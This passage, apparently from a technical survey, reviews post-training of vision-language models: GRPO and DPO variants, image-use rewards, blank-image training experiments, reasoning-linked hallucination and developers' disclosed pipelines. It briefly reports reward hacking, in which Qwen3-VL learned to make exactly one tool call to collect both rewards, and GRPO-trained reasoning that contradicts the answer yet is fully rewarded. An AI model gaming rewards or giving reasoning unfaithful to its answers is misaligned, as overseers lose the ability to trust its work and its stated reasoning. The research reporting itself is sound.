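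If three of the four answers had been correct, each correct one would have got only +0.58, and the wrong one −1.73. A rare success therefore changes the model more than a routine one. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *Same Reward, Different Skills* gives the probability that a group of $G$ answers includes both correct and wrong ones as $1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$, where $p$ is the model's chance of answering correctly. With five answers, that is 94% for a question the model gets right half the time, but only 23% for one it gets right 5% of the time. For this reason, *Faithful GRPO* (Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues, 2026) selected questions of intermediate difficulty for training.

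Developers often give half the reward for a correct answer and half for following a required format, such as putting the reasoning and the answer in separate marked sections. Once all the answers in a group follow the format, the format reward cancels out, and the advantages in the boat example are again +1.73 and −0.58.

A weakness of GRPO is that it gives every word piece in a response the same advantage. *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (2026) objects that this credits every reasoning step equally, whether or not it is correct. For example, if a response mentions a fishing pole and then correctly counts two men, the mention of the fishing pole also gets an advantage of +1.73.

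### What a program can check in an image

Numbers, multiple-choice letters and solutions to geometry problems are easy to check, and so is the position of an object if the training data contain a box drawn around it. The usual measure is intersection over union, the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover, which gives the model partial credit for a box that is close. If the true box is 100 pixels square and the model draws one of the same size 20 pixels too far to the right, the score is 8,000 / 12,000, or 0.67. At 50 pixels, it falls to 0.33.

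A model may also draw several boxes. Kancheti and colleagues pair predicted boxes with true ones to get the highest total overlap score, then divide that total by the number of predicted or true boxes, whichever is larger. If there is one true box and the model draws two, even a perfect match earns only half the reward, so the model can't gain by covering the picture with boxes. Their overlap score also accounts for the distance between the boxes' centres and any difference in shape.

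A program can check transcribed text in much the same way, for example by comparing a transcription of a shop sign with the true text and counting the wrong characters. *SAVOR* (2026) checks individual phrases in an answer against image annotations, object labels or text that a separate system has read from the image. It penalises an unsupported phrase if the model expressed high confidence in it.

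Long descriptions are much harder to check, since no list of annotations covers everything a model might truthfully mention. Tact is even harder to check. If someone uploads a photograph of a badly painted boat and asks for an opinion, there is no rule for deciding whether the reply is kind enough. Both cases still require judgements about which reply is better.

The boundary between verifiable rewards and model judgments is not always clear in practice. Kancheti and colleagues describe three extra rewards as verifiable, but only the one for boxes comes from a rule. A language model judges whether the reasoning supports the answer, and a vision-language model judges whether each sentence of the reasoning is true of the image. Those two rewards are more like the claim-by-claim checks in RLAIF-V than like marking a geometry problem, and the judge can make the same kinds of mistakes.

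Yes/no questions about objects are easy to check, so accuracy on them can serve as a reward for reducing hallucination. *Staying VIGILant* (2026) describes GRPO training on Qwen2.5-VL-7B with accuracy on POPE, a benchmark of such questions, as the reward. The trained model was competitive on MathVista, a test of mathematics with images, but did worse on hallucination benchmarks than the paper's own method, which directly trains the model to depend on the image.

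### Mixed preference optimisation

Researchers can also use known answers to make preference pairs. In 2024, the developers of InternVL, a family of open vision-language models, introduced mixed preference optimisation (MPO), which does this. The model answers each question several times with written reasoning. Responses that reach the known answer can serve as the chosen answers and the rest as the rejected ones, so nobody has to compare them.

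For open-ended questions, MPO instead takes one of the model's answers as the chosen one, cuts a copy of it off halfway and has the model complete it without the image. The completed version becomes the rejected answer, since anything the model adds must come from the text. The Apple researchers' method of hiding image vectors uses the same idea.

Training then combines three losses:

$$L_{\text{MPO}} = w_p L_{\text{DPO}} + w_q L_{\text{quality}} + w_g L_{\text{SFT}}$$

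The weights $w$ set the importance of each loss. The first is the ordinary DPO loss on the pair. The quality loss is computed on each answer separately and pushes the implied reward of the chosen answer above a threshold and that of the rejected answer below it. The last is the supervised fine-tuning loss on the chosen answer. Like the anchor in mDPO, the quality and fine-tuning losses help keep the chosen answer from becoming less likely.

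MPO thus combines GRPO's checkable signal with DPO's simpler training, and it doesn't need to generate new answers at every step. However, once the model has changed, the pairs no longer reflect its current mistakes. MPO also shares GRPO's problem with credit, because a response that ends in the right answer becomes the chosen one even if its reasoning is faulty.

The InternVL developers reported that MPO raised InternVL2-8B's accuracy on MathVista by 8.7 points, but the benefit may not extend to all tasks. *Qwen Look Again* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared the later InternVL2.5-8B with and without MPO. The MPO version scored higher on MMStar (65.7% against 61.5%), whose questions require the image, but lower on MMBench (73.8% against 79.4%) and slightly lower on three other tests.

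### Training on blank pictures

A correct answer to a question about an image doesn't prove that the model used the image. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models*, tested this by corrupting the training data. They trained Qwen2.5-VL with GRPO on the 2,100 training problems in Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams. In one version, they replaced every diagram with a blank image, and in another, with a diagram from a randomly chosen problem. In a third, they kept the diagrams and removed the text of the problems. They then tested all the models on four mathematics benchmarks with the original images and text. The table shows the average accuracy.

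| Training | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 39.72% | 50.89% |
| Normal GRPO | 44.74% | 53.52% |
| GRPO with blank images | 42.25% | 53.15% |
| GRPO with mismatched images | 42.45% | 54.23% |
| GRPO without the problem text | 42.34% | 53.51% |

The small model kept about half of the normal gain when trained on blank or mismatched images. The larger one kept 86% of it with blank images and did better with mismatched images than with the correct ones. That lead is only 0.7 points and comes from two of the four benchmarks, so it doesn't show that mismatched diagrams are better for training. Still, the correct diagrams helped surprisingly little.

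A model can learn even when the diagram is blank because it sometimes answers correctly, either by luck or because the text contains enough information. Before training, the 7B model solved 9.7% of the Geometry3K problems with blank images, and the 3B model solved 7.6%. GRPO rewards the correct responses and discourages the rest. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the training mostly strengthens reasoning abilities the language model already has, and that larger models have more to strengthen.

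The trained models still use images. When the team blanked out the test images too, the normally trained 7B model's average fell from 53.52% to 30.68%. But the model apparently hadn't needed images to improve during training, and results on MathVerse, one of the four benchmarks, point the same way. Normal GRPO raised the 7B model's accuracy by 5 points on problems where most of the information is in the text, but by less than 2 points where most of it is in the diagram.

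Zhang and colleagues also say that images can hinder a small model, but their evidence for this is weaker. It comes from one difficult benchmark, where the untrained 3B model scored 18.9% with blank images and 18.2% with the real ones.

*Same Reward, Different Skills* reports a similar experiment with three runs per condition. Normal training raised the 3B model's accuracy on the Geometry3K test problems from 17.5% to 41.3%. Training with plain grey images produced 52% of that gain, and training without any image produced 57%. For the 7B model, grey images produced 78% of the gain (margin of error 64% to 92%). Grey-image training also produced about half of the gain on the problems for which the original 3B model had already given a readable answer, which suggests that the improvement was not only in answer formatting.

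Geometry problems may be unusually suited to learning without images because they rely so much on deduction, but Zhang and colleagues found much the same with CLEVR, a set of questions about simple rendered objects. The 7B model averaged 51.93% on the mathematics benchmarks after training on CLEVR with the real images and 52.37% after training with blank ones. The real images therefore did not improve its mathematics, though this comparison doesn't test whether they made it better at seeing the objects.

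### Longer reasoning and more hallucination

Reinforcement learning with checkable answers usually trains a model to reason at length before it answers. In *More Thinking, Less Seeing?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared eight such reasoning models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they were built from, using five benchmarks that test perception more than reasoning, including MMHal-Bench. The reasoning models did worse throughout, at both the 3B and 7B sizes.

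The team also compared types of training on four of these benchmarks. The original models scored highest, models trained with reinforcement learning alone came second, and models given supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning scored lowest. Liu and colleagues suspect that supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate a rigid style of reasoning. In one of their examples, a fine-tuned model reasons at length about a shoe and wrongly concludes that its laces are already tied.

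The team then built its own benchmark, with 500 questions on perception and 500 on reasoning. At the 7B size, the four models trained with reinforcement learning alone scored between 60.3% and 63.3% on perception, and the two fine-tuned before reinforcement learning scored 55.7% and 59.2%. The pattern did not hold at the 3B size, where the one model fine-tuned first scored 50.6%, between the other two.

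To find the cause, Liu and colleagues measured attention, the weights that determine how strongly each earlier token influences the next one. Compared with the original models, the reasoning models gave more weight to the instruction and less to the image, especially in the deeper layers. When the team made a model reason for longer, the weight on the image fell further. In one case, a model correctly said that the picture contained a grey wall when it reasoned for the normal length, but got this wrong when it reasoned for longer.

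Accuracy typically rose as the reasoning got longer and then fell, and leaving the reasoning empty also lowered accuracy. The best length was greater for mathematics than for questions about what is in the picture.

Attention to the image may decline partly because the image makes up a smaller share of the context as the response grows, as Chu and colleagues point out. With 1,000 image tokens and a 50-token question, the image is 87% of the context after 100 tokens of response but only 33% after 2,000. They conclude that attention to the image must fall, but their derivation assumes that every token carries about the same amount of information, which is doubtful. When they prompted a model to look at the image again, it produced text about looking again, but its attention to the image did not increase and it did not hallucinate less.

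Other work has traced how errors in the reasoning reach the answer. *Seeing Through the Chain* (Fang, Li et al., 2026) found that most answers contained a hallucination when the reasoning did, but almost none did when the reasoning was free of them. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models* (Ma, Suo et al., 2026) measured attention while the model R1-Onevision wrote its final answers. Less than 4% went to the image, and almost all the rest went to the model's own reasoning. By that point, an object hallucinated in the reasoning may influence the answer more than the image does.

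Ma and colleagues also divided the reasoning steps into ordinary ones and associative ones, in which the model moves from what it sees to what might go with it. The associative steps had about five times the hallucination rate of the ordinary ones. This is plausible, but GPT-5 sorted the steps before people checked them, and a step may look associative because it strays from the picture.

These results don't prove that reinforcement learning causes the hallucinations, because Liu and colleagues compared finished models from different developers, which differ in training data as well as methods. The models also all came from the Qwen2.5-VL family. Following one model through training gives better evidence. *Same Reward, Different Skills* trained a 3B model for 400 steps on Geometry3K with the real images and a trainable encoder. The model's accuracy on the geometry test rose from 17.5% to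 about 44%, but its accuracy at reading the coordinates of a named point in a plot fell from 45.5% to about 41%. A second run gave nearly the same result. The loss isn't inevitable, since real images helped a 7B model on the plot task by 3.5 points in a shorter run with a frozen encoder.

Kancheti and colleagues found that GRPO can also make a model's reasoning less consistent with its answers. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on examples of reasoning about spatial questions and then trained it with ordinary GRPO. Over 1,000 steps, accuracy rose from 57.7% to 65.1%, but the share of responses whose reasoning contradicted the final answer rose from 7.4% to 26.1%. In one example, the model's reasoning concludes "lamp", but it answers "box", which is correct. Such a response receives the full reward because GRPO rewards only the final answer and the format. The original model scored 64.2% when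 it answered without reasoning, so the training improved on that score by less than one point.

### Rewards for using the image

Several teams have tried to reward the model for using the image as well as for answering correctly. *Vision-SR1* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) has the model describe the relevant parts of the image before it reasons and answers. The same model then receives the question and the description without the image. If it still answers correctly, the description earns a reward. The method needs no outside judge, but training takes about a quarter longer than with ordinary GRPO.

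Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 41.5% over seven benchmarks before training, 50.7% after training with the answer reward alone, and 52.2% with the description reward added. On HallusionBench, a test of hallucination and visual illusions, adding the description reward raised the score from 66.6% to 68.9%. MiMo-VL-7B, a model from another developer, gained more from the description reward, rising from 46.0% to 49.5%.

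It is less clear that the models came to rely more on the image. Li and colleagues measured how often the 7B model answered correctly even though its description did not contain enough information to do so. They report that the extra reward lowered this rate from 10.1% to 9.8%, but a simple average of their seven results shows no change. The reward also requires a description only to be sufficient, not true. For example, "Two men are in the boat, and one has a fishing pole" is sufficient for counting the men even if neither has a fishing pole.

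Kancheti and colleagues check whether each sentence in the reasoning is true and whether the reasoning supports the answer (consistency). They set minimum levels for these scores, such as 95% for consistency, and give a score more weight whenever the model falls below its minimum, instead of simply adding the scores to the reward. The two judged scores count only for correct answers, since the model could otherwise earn them with coherent, accurate reasoning that leads to a wrong answer.

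This lowered the share of contradictory responses from 26.1% to 1.7% and raised the share of true statements about the image from 72.7% to 86.0%. Average accuracy rose from 65.2% to 67.2%, though it fell slightly on two of the seven benchmarks. Different models judged the responses in training and in the final evaluation, which makes it less likely that the model had only learned to score well with one judge. Most of the improvement in consistency did not depend on the adjustable weights. With fixed weights, and with each score compared separately within the group, only 1.1% of responses were contradictory.

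*Qwen Look Again* takes a more direct approach. Chu and colleagues first used reinforcement learning to teach a model to pause and reflect while reasoning. The rewards depended on correct answers, format, and the number and length of the reflections, but not on whether the model described the image correctly. They then corrected errors in the resulting responses and fine-tuned the original model on 40,000 of them, inserting a fresh copy of the image tokens wherever a reflection began.

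The share of mentioned objects that were invented (CHAIR's per-object measure) fell from 9.4% to 3.7%. Reinforcement learning without the extra image tokens lowered it only to 8.7%, and the tokens without the training lowered it to 6.4%, so showing the model the image again evidently helped more than rewarding it for reflecting. However, the team counted only objects in the final conclusion and didn't report how many real objects the model mentioned in this comparison, so shorter conclusions may account for some of the decrease. The average time to answer a question from a college-level benchmark also rose from 9 to 22 seconds.

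Training can also reward attention itself. *From Narrow to Panoramic Vision* (2026) adds a reward for attending more to image tokens relative to the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions. The model could increase this reward just by attending less to the system prompt, and attending to the image doesn't guarantee that the model interprets it correctly.

Fang and colleagues return to preference pairs. A stronger model corrects hallucinations in the reasoning, and the corrected version becomes the chosen one. The rejected versions are the original and two deliberately bad ones, made by hiding parts of the image or telling the model to rely on its expectations. DPO then trains the model on the reasoning alone and on the reasoning together with the answer. This gives the reasoning its own training signal, which checking the final answer can't provide. Fang and colleagues report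 fewer hallucinations across several reasoning models.

Changing the questions instead of the reward has given the clearest evidence that checkable answers can teach a model to use the image. *Same Reward, Different Skills* uses plots of labelled points with questions such as "Consider the point with the smallest y-coordinate. What is its x-coordinate?" Many of the plots come in pairs that share a question but have different answers, so the model can't work out the answer from the text alone. Ordinary GRPO on 2,880 such prompts raised a 7B model's accuracy on more crowded plots from 42.5% to 87.5%. Training on grey images, which had worked well for geometry, produced almost no improvement here. Because the encoder stayed frozen, the model must have learned to make better use of the same visual information.

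The model also improved at reading the coordinates of a named point, a task it was not trained on. But training only on these plots lowered its accuracy on a broad set of ordinary questions from 50.9% to 41.9%. Training on a mixture that was one-third plots avoided this loss and kept more than 80% of the gain from training on plots alone for the same number of steps. The approach has not yet been tested on photographs, where it is much harder to make sure that a question can't be answered without looking at the image.

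## What released models do after supervised fine-tuning

When Zhang and colleagues introduced the MM-RLHF dataset in February 2025, they wrote that leading vision-language models "only progress to the Supervised Fine-tuning (SFT) stage", which left truthfulness, safety and human preferences largely unaddressed. As evidence, they cited the reports on Qwen2-VL (Alibaba), Molmo (Allen Institute for AI), InternVL 1.5 (Shanghai AI Laboratory), NVLM (NVIDIA) and Pixtral 12B (Mistral).

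The claim is narrow. All five models listed date from 2024 and have downloadable weights. The list leaves out GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although the team used answers from both in its dataset. The wording is also cautious. Zhang and colleagues wrote that models "seldom" go through a "rigorous" alignment stage, and one quick round of DPO might not count as rigorous. The survey by Yu, Zhang and colleagues makes the same claim, but it shares authors with MM-RLHF, so it adds little independent support.

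Zhang and colleagues' claim was also going out of date as they made it. The InternVL developers had introduced mixed preference optimisation (MPO) in 2024, some months after the report that Zhang and colleagues cited. Alibaba's report on Qwen2.5-VL, which appeared in the same month as MM-RLHF, describes SFT followed by DPO. By April 2026, researchers treated SFT followed by reinforcement learning with checkable answers as normal. *Beyond SFT-to-RL* (2026) calls these two stages the standard pipeline, uses them as its baseline, and proposes an extra stage between them.

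### Qwen3-VL, stage by stage

Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, from November 2025, is two generations newer than the Qwen2-VL that Zhang and colleagues cited. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* describes its later training in unusual detail.

The team ran SFT in two passes, the first with inputs of up to 32,000 tokens and the second with inputs of up to 256,000, enough for a textbook or a two-hour video. It released two versions of each model, so it prepared the examples in two formats. The "instruct" version answers directly, and the "thinking" version writes out its reasoning first. For the thinking version, the team removed every illustrated math problem that a text-only Qwen3 model could solve without the picture. This was a sensible precaution, given how much other models learned from geometry problems with blank diagrams. The team doesn't mention applying the same filter to the problems it later used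 in reinforcement learning.

Reward models built from Qwen2.5-VL filtered the SFT answers, so judgements about quality already influence training at this stage. They give only a weak preference signal because the filtering just removes bad answers from the data.

In the text-only stage that followed, the smaller models first trained on answers that stronger models had written. Then each small model wrote its own answers, and training moved its probabilities for the next word piece towards the stronger model's. The stage changed only the language model, but the team reports that reasoning about images also improved.

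Reinforcement learning came last, in two phases. The first covered mathematics, programming, logic, visual puzzles and locating objects, all tasks with checkable answers. The team had an early version of its largest model answer each image question 16 times and dropped any question it always got wrong. Each model in the family then answered the remaining questions 16 times, and the team removed those it got right more than 90% of the time, since they would have taught it little.

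The second phase, general reinforcement learning, went back to the ordinary tasks of SFT: answering questions, writing captions, transcribing text, parsing documents, locating objects and reading clocks. The team used one reward for helpfulness, accuracy and style, which it calls preference alignment, and another for following the user's instructions on content, format and length. It also collected prompts that tended to set off bad habits, such as repeating a phrase or switching languages halfway, because these habits are so rare in ordinary use that a penalty would otherwise hardly ever have applied.

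The judges in this phase were Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct and Qwen3. The team describes no stage in which people ranked answers, so "human preferences" here means a model's estimate of what people would like. The choice of judge matters because Qwen3 reads only text and must judge an answer about a photograph from the reference answer alone. MMHal-Bench has the same problem. The report doesn't specify which judge scored which tasks.

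The team also ran into reward hacking in a separate round of training, where the model learned to use tools while looking at an image. One reward depended on the final answer and another on whether the reasoning made sense of what the tools returned. Models judged both. Early versions learned to make exactly one tool call, however hard the question was, because that was enough to earn both rewards. To fix this, the team added a third reward that compares the number of calls with an estimate of how many the task needs.

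Under the heading of alignment, the team reports the finished models' results on three benchmarks, two mainly about following instructions and one about hallucination. Those scores reflect the whole pipeline, so it is hard to tell how much the preference reward contributed. None of the benchmarks tests whether the model refuses harmful requests.

### Other ways to continue

STEP3-VL-10B, which the Chinese company StepFun released in January 2026, follows a similar order with a different balance. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* describes 600 rounds of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, followed by 300 rounds of what the team calls RLHF. Each round used 512 questions, with 16 answers per question in the checkable rounds and eight in the RLHF rounds. In total, about 4.9 million answers were scored for correctness and 1.2 million for preference. A further 500 rounds,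 also with checkable answers, taught the model to combine several of its own attempts. The encoder stayed frozen throughout, so reinforcement learning could change how the language model used visual information but not what information the encoder extracted.

For the RLHF rounds, the team chose questions with no definite answer. A reward model compared each new answer with one from a stronger StepFun model, reasoned about the two, and gave a score. Any human feedback was therefore indirect at best. Some of the prompts come from public arenas, where people compare chatbots' answers, but the team doesn't mention using human rankings to train the reward model.

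StepFun added several penalties to the preference score, two of which directly concern truthfulness. An answer with an invented reference or link gets no reward, and an overconfident answer gets a reduced reward. StepFun describes these penalties as safety constraints, though they have little to do with refusing harmful requests.

NVIDIA has changed its approach since NVLM. *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) describes a model for text, images, video and audio that went through five rounds of training after SFT, starting with MPO. For the MPO round, the team sorted the model's answers to image questions by correctness alone, so the round used no preference judgments.

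The next four rounds alternated between text and other inputs. The image round used roughly 74,000 questions about charts, mathematics, games, general visual content and where to click on a screen, with all answers scored by rules. The two text rounds mixed checkable rewards with RLHF and trained only the language model. Because the language model also writes the answers about images, habits it picks up from RLHF on text, such as a helpful tone, may carry over. But the scoring of those text answers never involved comparing a description with a picture.

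The NVIDIA team trained the model to admit when it couldn't tell by including questions that could not be answered from the image, or that came with the wrong image, and rewarding the model for declining. These made up about 4,000 of the 120,000 prompts in the round that mixed images, video and sound. This is one of the few cases in which a developer describes a reward for abstaining. The reward needs no preference judgements, because the team already knows which questions have no answer.

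Tencent's Youtu-VL, a 4-billion-parameter model, went through three rounds of reinforcement learning after SFT, on perception, then science and mathematics, then general tasks. Its developers favoured questions with objective answers and dropped multiple-choice and true/false questions, which a model can get right by guessing. They used a language model to grade responses, with a detailed marking scheme, only for complex instructions that rules could not check.

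*LoopVL*, a one-billion-parameter research model, received the least training after supervised fine-tuning. Its team ran one short round of GRPO that rewarded answers matching the reference, and raised the limit on answer length from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens during training to encourage short reasoning before long reasoning.

### Models that stop

Some developers still end training with SFT. The clearest example is MOSS-VL, an 11.3-billion-parameter model that the OpenMOSS team released in August 2026. The *MOSS-VL Technical Report* (2026) describes two supervised stages and states that neither uses reinforcement learning.

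The second stage teaches MOSS-VL, which can watch live video, to decide after every frame whether to speak or keep quiet. For example, a user might ask it to speak up once, when a particular thing happens. The team built 560,000 training examples in which the right moment was already known, and added two special tokens, one for silence and one for a reply, so that choosing between them is ordinary next-word prediction. On a test of whether a model raises an alert unprompted, MOSS-VL scored 66.0, while the best open competitor scored 37.5. SFT may be enough even for behaviour that looks like a matter of judgement, when developers can construct the right behaviour in advance.

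The Allen Institute for AI, which made the Molmo model that Zhang and colleagues cited, has also kept to SFT. *Molmo2* (Clark, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes three stages: training on captions and on pointing at objects, SFT on a broad mixture, and a short continuation with longer inputs. The developers used human preferences only to evaluate the result. In that comparison, Molmo2 matched or beat other open-weight models and beat GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. So people can prefer a model's answers even when its developers never trained it on preferences.

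Human judgement shaped Molmo2's training examples. For one dataset, annotators wrote 140,000 questions about videos. Claude Sonnet 4.5 drafted an answer to each from a written description of the video, and the annotator either accepted the draft or worked with Claude to improve it. Clark and colleagues trained only on the final answers, although an unsatisfactory draft and its improved version would make a natural preference pair, much like the corrections in RLHF-V.

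In *MolmoWeb*, Gupta, Wolters and colleagues (2026) turned Molmo2 into an agent that carries out tasks on websites by looking at screenshots. They again used only SFT, on recordings of people and other programs completing tasks. For most of the machine-made recordings, a language model judged whether the attempt had succeeded, and the team discarded the failures, which reinforcement learning would have used as examples of what not to do.

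MolmoWeb's results suggest that further training could help. On WebVoyager, a set of tasks on live websites, the larger model succeeded 78.2% of the time. When it had four attempts at each task, at least one succeeded 94.7% of the time. The model could evidently do most of the tasks it failed, but not reliably. Such tasks suit group-based methods like GRPO, and Gupta and colleagues suggest using reinforcement learning to improve the model further.

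A vision-language model whose own training stops at SFT may still contain a language model that went through RLHF or DPO on text before it was connected to an image encoder. Some effects of that earlier training may survive, but it could not have taught the model to check an answer against an image.

### The models compared

The table shows which methods the developers describe for the finished vision-language model. It leaves out any earlier training of the language model alone. "No" means the described pipeline has no such stage, and "not stated" means the developers don't mention one.

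| Model | SFT | DPO or similar | RL from a reward model or judge | RL with checkable answers | Stated safety training on images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL (Nov 2025) | Yes | Not stated | Yes, model judges | Yes | Not stated, apart from filtering harmful SFT examples |
| Molmo2 (Jan 2026) | Yes | No | No | No | Not stated |
| STEP3-VL-10B (Jan 2026) | Yes | Not stated | Yes, a model comparing answers | Yes | Penalties for invented references and overconfidence; refusals not stated |
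| Youtu-VL (2026) | Yes | Not stated | Yes, for complex instructions | Yes | Not stated |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni (Apr 2026) | Yes | Yes, pairs labelled by correctness | On text only | Yes | A stated aim; no refusal training on images described |
| MolmoWeb (Apr 2026) | Yes | No | No | No | Not stated |
| MOSS-VL (Aug 2026) | Yes | No | No | No | Not stated |
| LoopVL (Sept 2026) | Yes | Not stated | Not stated | Yes | Not stated |

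Taken literally, the 2025 claim no longer fits these models. Five of the eight go on to reinforcement learning, including the successors to two of the models that Zhang and colleagues named. However, eight models are a small sample, and two of the three that stop at SFT come from the same institute.

Their underlying complaint has held up better. All five models were trained on questions with checkable answers, which mostly rewards getting mathematics, charts and object positions right. Any preference signal comes from another model or applies only to text. None of the developers describes a training stage in which people compared answers to questions about images, as the annotators for MM-RLHF did.

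The last column has the fewest entries. *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* comes closest to an exception. It lists safety for text, images and video among the aims of reinforcement learning, and its developers added safety data from an earlier NVIDIA language model during SFT. But its description of the image round covers only questions with correct answers and questions the model should decline because the image doesn't answer them. Developers may have done safety training without reporting it, since technical reports are partly advertisements and mathematics benchmark scores promote a model better than refusal rates do.

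Other large open model families also used reinforcement learning or preference pairs in 2025. InternVL3.5 went through MPO and then online reinforcement learning. Zhipu combined checkable rewards with RLHF for GLM-4.5V. When it announced Llama 4, Meta described a light round of SFT, then online reinforcement learning, then a light round of DPO. Google trained Gemma 3 with both checkable answers and reward models based on human feedback. The standard version of Moonshot's Kimi-VL stopped at SFT, and only the "Thinking" version went on to reinforcement learning. In families with several versions, whether a model had reinforcement learning can therefore depend on the version.

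### What closed developers disclose

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish system cards or technical reports with their models, but these give much less detail about training than the open developers do. The most specific account of training on images dates from 2023, when OpenAI wrote in its GPT-4V system card that it had fine-tuned the model with RLHF to produce answers that human trainers preferred. It had also added image-and-text data to strengthen refusals of requests for illicit advice and of requests to guess things about people that a photograph can't show. At least one leading model therefore had both preference training and safety training on images well before MM-RLHF, which is a good reason to read the claim by Zhang and colleagues as one about open models.

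Later documents tend to describe post-training for the model as a whole. OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5 describes reinforcement learning for reasoning and reports tests with harmful requests that include images, but it does not describe preference data for images. Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 lists human feedback and Constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against written principles. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 describes SFT, reward modelling and reinforcement learning, with both verifiable rewards and rewards from models.

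All of these models now have successors. Outsiders can learn from documents like these that a company used preference training, but not how many of the comparisons involved an image or whether a person or a model made each one.

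## Why many developers stop at supervised fine-tuning

The developers of recent models that stop at supervised fine-tuning (SFT) say little about why. The *MOSS-VL Technical Report* notes that post-training uses neither reinforcement learning nor a thinking mode, then moves on to the data. Clark and colleagues introduce Molmo2's three supervised stages without discussing an alternative. Most of the reasons below are therefore inferences by outsiders, best tested against what developers did and the results when researchers trained the same model both ways.

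To keep Molmo2 fully open, Clark and colleagues built its data without distilling proprietary models, a stated principle that may be relevant here. Much of the ready-made preference data conflicts with that aim, since GPT-4V rated the answers in VLFeedback, and GPT-4o and Claude wrote many of those in MM-RLHF. The principle makes preference training less convenient but doesn't rule it out, since the RLAIF-V team used open models as judges.

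### Cost and complexity

Preference training can take a lot of labor and computation. Human rankings are slow to collect (MM-RLHF took more than 50 people two months), PPO uses four models at once, and reinforcement learning generates new answers throughout training. Images add to the computation. Suppose a picture takes up 1,000 tokens and an answer 200. An SFT step on one example processes 1,200 tokens, while a GRPO update on 16 answers processes 19,200, unless the software reuses the picture's computation across answers. The model also has to write those 16 answers first, one token at a time.

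Hyperparameter tuning adds to the computing cost. For MM-RLHF, Zhang and colleagues used a cluster of 32 H800 GPUs and searched over five learning rates and five weights for the added SFT loss, or up to 25 combinations per model. They ran their smaller experiments on a fifth of the data to save computation.

These costs don't explain particularly well why developers stop at SFT. Molmo2's developers stopped there even though they were willing to pay for human work. Their annotators described 104,000 videos aloud, in captions that average 924 words after editing, and marked objects and events for more than 650,000 video queries. MOSS-VL's developers also stopped at SFT, though slow generation should be less of a problem for their model than for most. Its language model reads the image through separate attention layers, so the image tokens never join the text sequence. It starts answering 2.8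 times as fast as Qwen3-VL-8B, and 5.1 times as fast when there is more visual input.

DPO also avoids most of this expense. *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT* (Song, Yun and colleagues, 2025) used 20,000 preference pairs for most of its experiments. A DPO round of that size would be a small addition to MOSS-VL's main SFT stage, which had 7.6 million examples. Labeling can also take little compute, as RLAIF-V showed with 48 hours on one machine.

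Preference training can also make a good model worse. When Song and colleagues increased the number of preference pairs from 20,000 to 60,000, the average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 61.0 to 61.4. With 150,000 pairs, it fell to 54.7, and the score for reading charts and text fell from 64.0 with 60,000 pairs to 50.1. They kept every other setting fixed and think a different learning rate or weight decay might have limited the decline. A team with little experience of DPO would have to test such changes itself.

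### Preferences inherited from the language model

A developer might skip preference training because the underlying language model has already had it. Before a chat model is fine-tuned on images, it is already polite, follows instructions and declines some requests. If these behaviors carry over to the vision-language model, repeating preference training with images may seem wasteful.

Some developers take care to preserve the language model they start from. The MOSS-VL team kept the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B and inserted 12 new ones for reading images. They set the new layers to have no effect at first, so training began with the language model intact. Clark and colleagues built Molmo2 on Qwen3 and OLMo models, and made 9.1% of its fine-tuning mixture text-only to preserve its command of language. Neither team describes its approach as a substitute for preference training.

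A language model that is intact when vision-language training starts may not stay intact, however. After the first stage, the MOSS-VL team trained the whole model on about 1.1 trillion tokens before starting SFT. Much shorter training can also change a language model noticeably. Song and colleagues trained the same small vision-language model on 20,000 examples with either SFT or DPO, then tested it on MMLU, a text-only exam in academic and professional subjects. It scored 34.7% after SFT and 46.8% after DPO. MMLU measures knowledge rather than behavior, and two other text tests showed little difference, so this result is not direct evidence about inherited preferences. But it is a reason not to assume that the language model retains what it learned earlier.

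The inherited preferences come from text, so they explain a model's tone better than its truthfulness about images. Whether the model keeps its inherited refusals is a separate question.

### Preferences passed on through the training answers

Preferences can also enter through the SFT data. If a stronger, preference-trained model writes the example answers, a student model that imitates them picks up some of their style, structure and caution without being trained on comparisons itself. The student benefits from preference work that the stronger model's developer already did.

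Much current SFT data is made this way. *Beyond SFT-to-RL*, for example, uses about 1.37 million answers written by Google's Gemini models. Molmo2 is a less direct case, since Claude's drafts could shape the wording of the example answers about videos. Molmo2's good results with human judges suggest that good examples can teach a model much of what people like.

*Beyond SFT-to-RL* argues, however, that SFT on another model's answers can change a capable model's behavior without making it match its teacher. A weak model gains enough from the teacher to make up for this, but a strong one may lose good behaviors it already had.

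The paper's remedy, PRISM, adds a stage between SFT and reinforcement learning. The model answers each question, and two scoring networks compare its answer with Gemini's, one on the description of the image and the other on the reasoning. The scoring networks learn from the usual pairwise loss, with Gemini's answer always as the preferred one. GRPO then trains the model to raise its combined score, while the scoring networks keep learning from its new answers. PRISM omits the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model because this stage is meant to correct that model.

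This extra stage raised Qwen3-VL-4B's average score on seven benchmarks by 4.4 points over SFT and GRPO alone, and Qwen3-VL-8B's by 6.0 points. The gains suggest that imitating 1.37 million examples had not taught the models everything they could learn from the teacher, and that comparing their own answers with the teacher's taught them more. The benchmarks mostly cover mathematics and academic questions, so they don't measure how much of Gemini's manner the models had picked up.

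### What leaderboards reward

Most questions in public benchmarks have short, known answers, so a developer who wants a high ranking plausibly has little reason to work on the tone of a long description. The Molmo2 report provides a little evidence for this. Clark and colleagues reduced the share of video questions in the training mixture because scores on video benchmarks levelled off quickly. This was a sensible use of a limited budget, but it means they chose the training mixture partly on the basis of benchmark scores.

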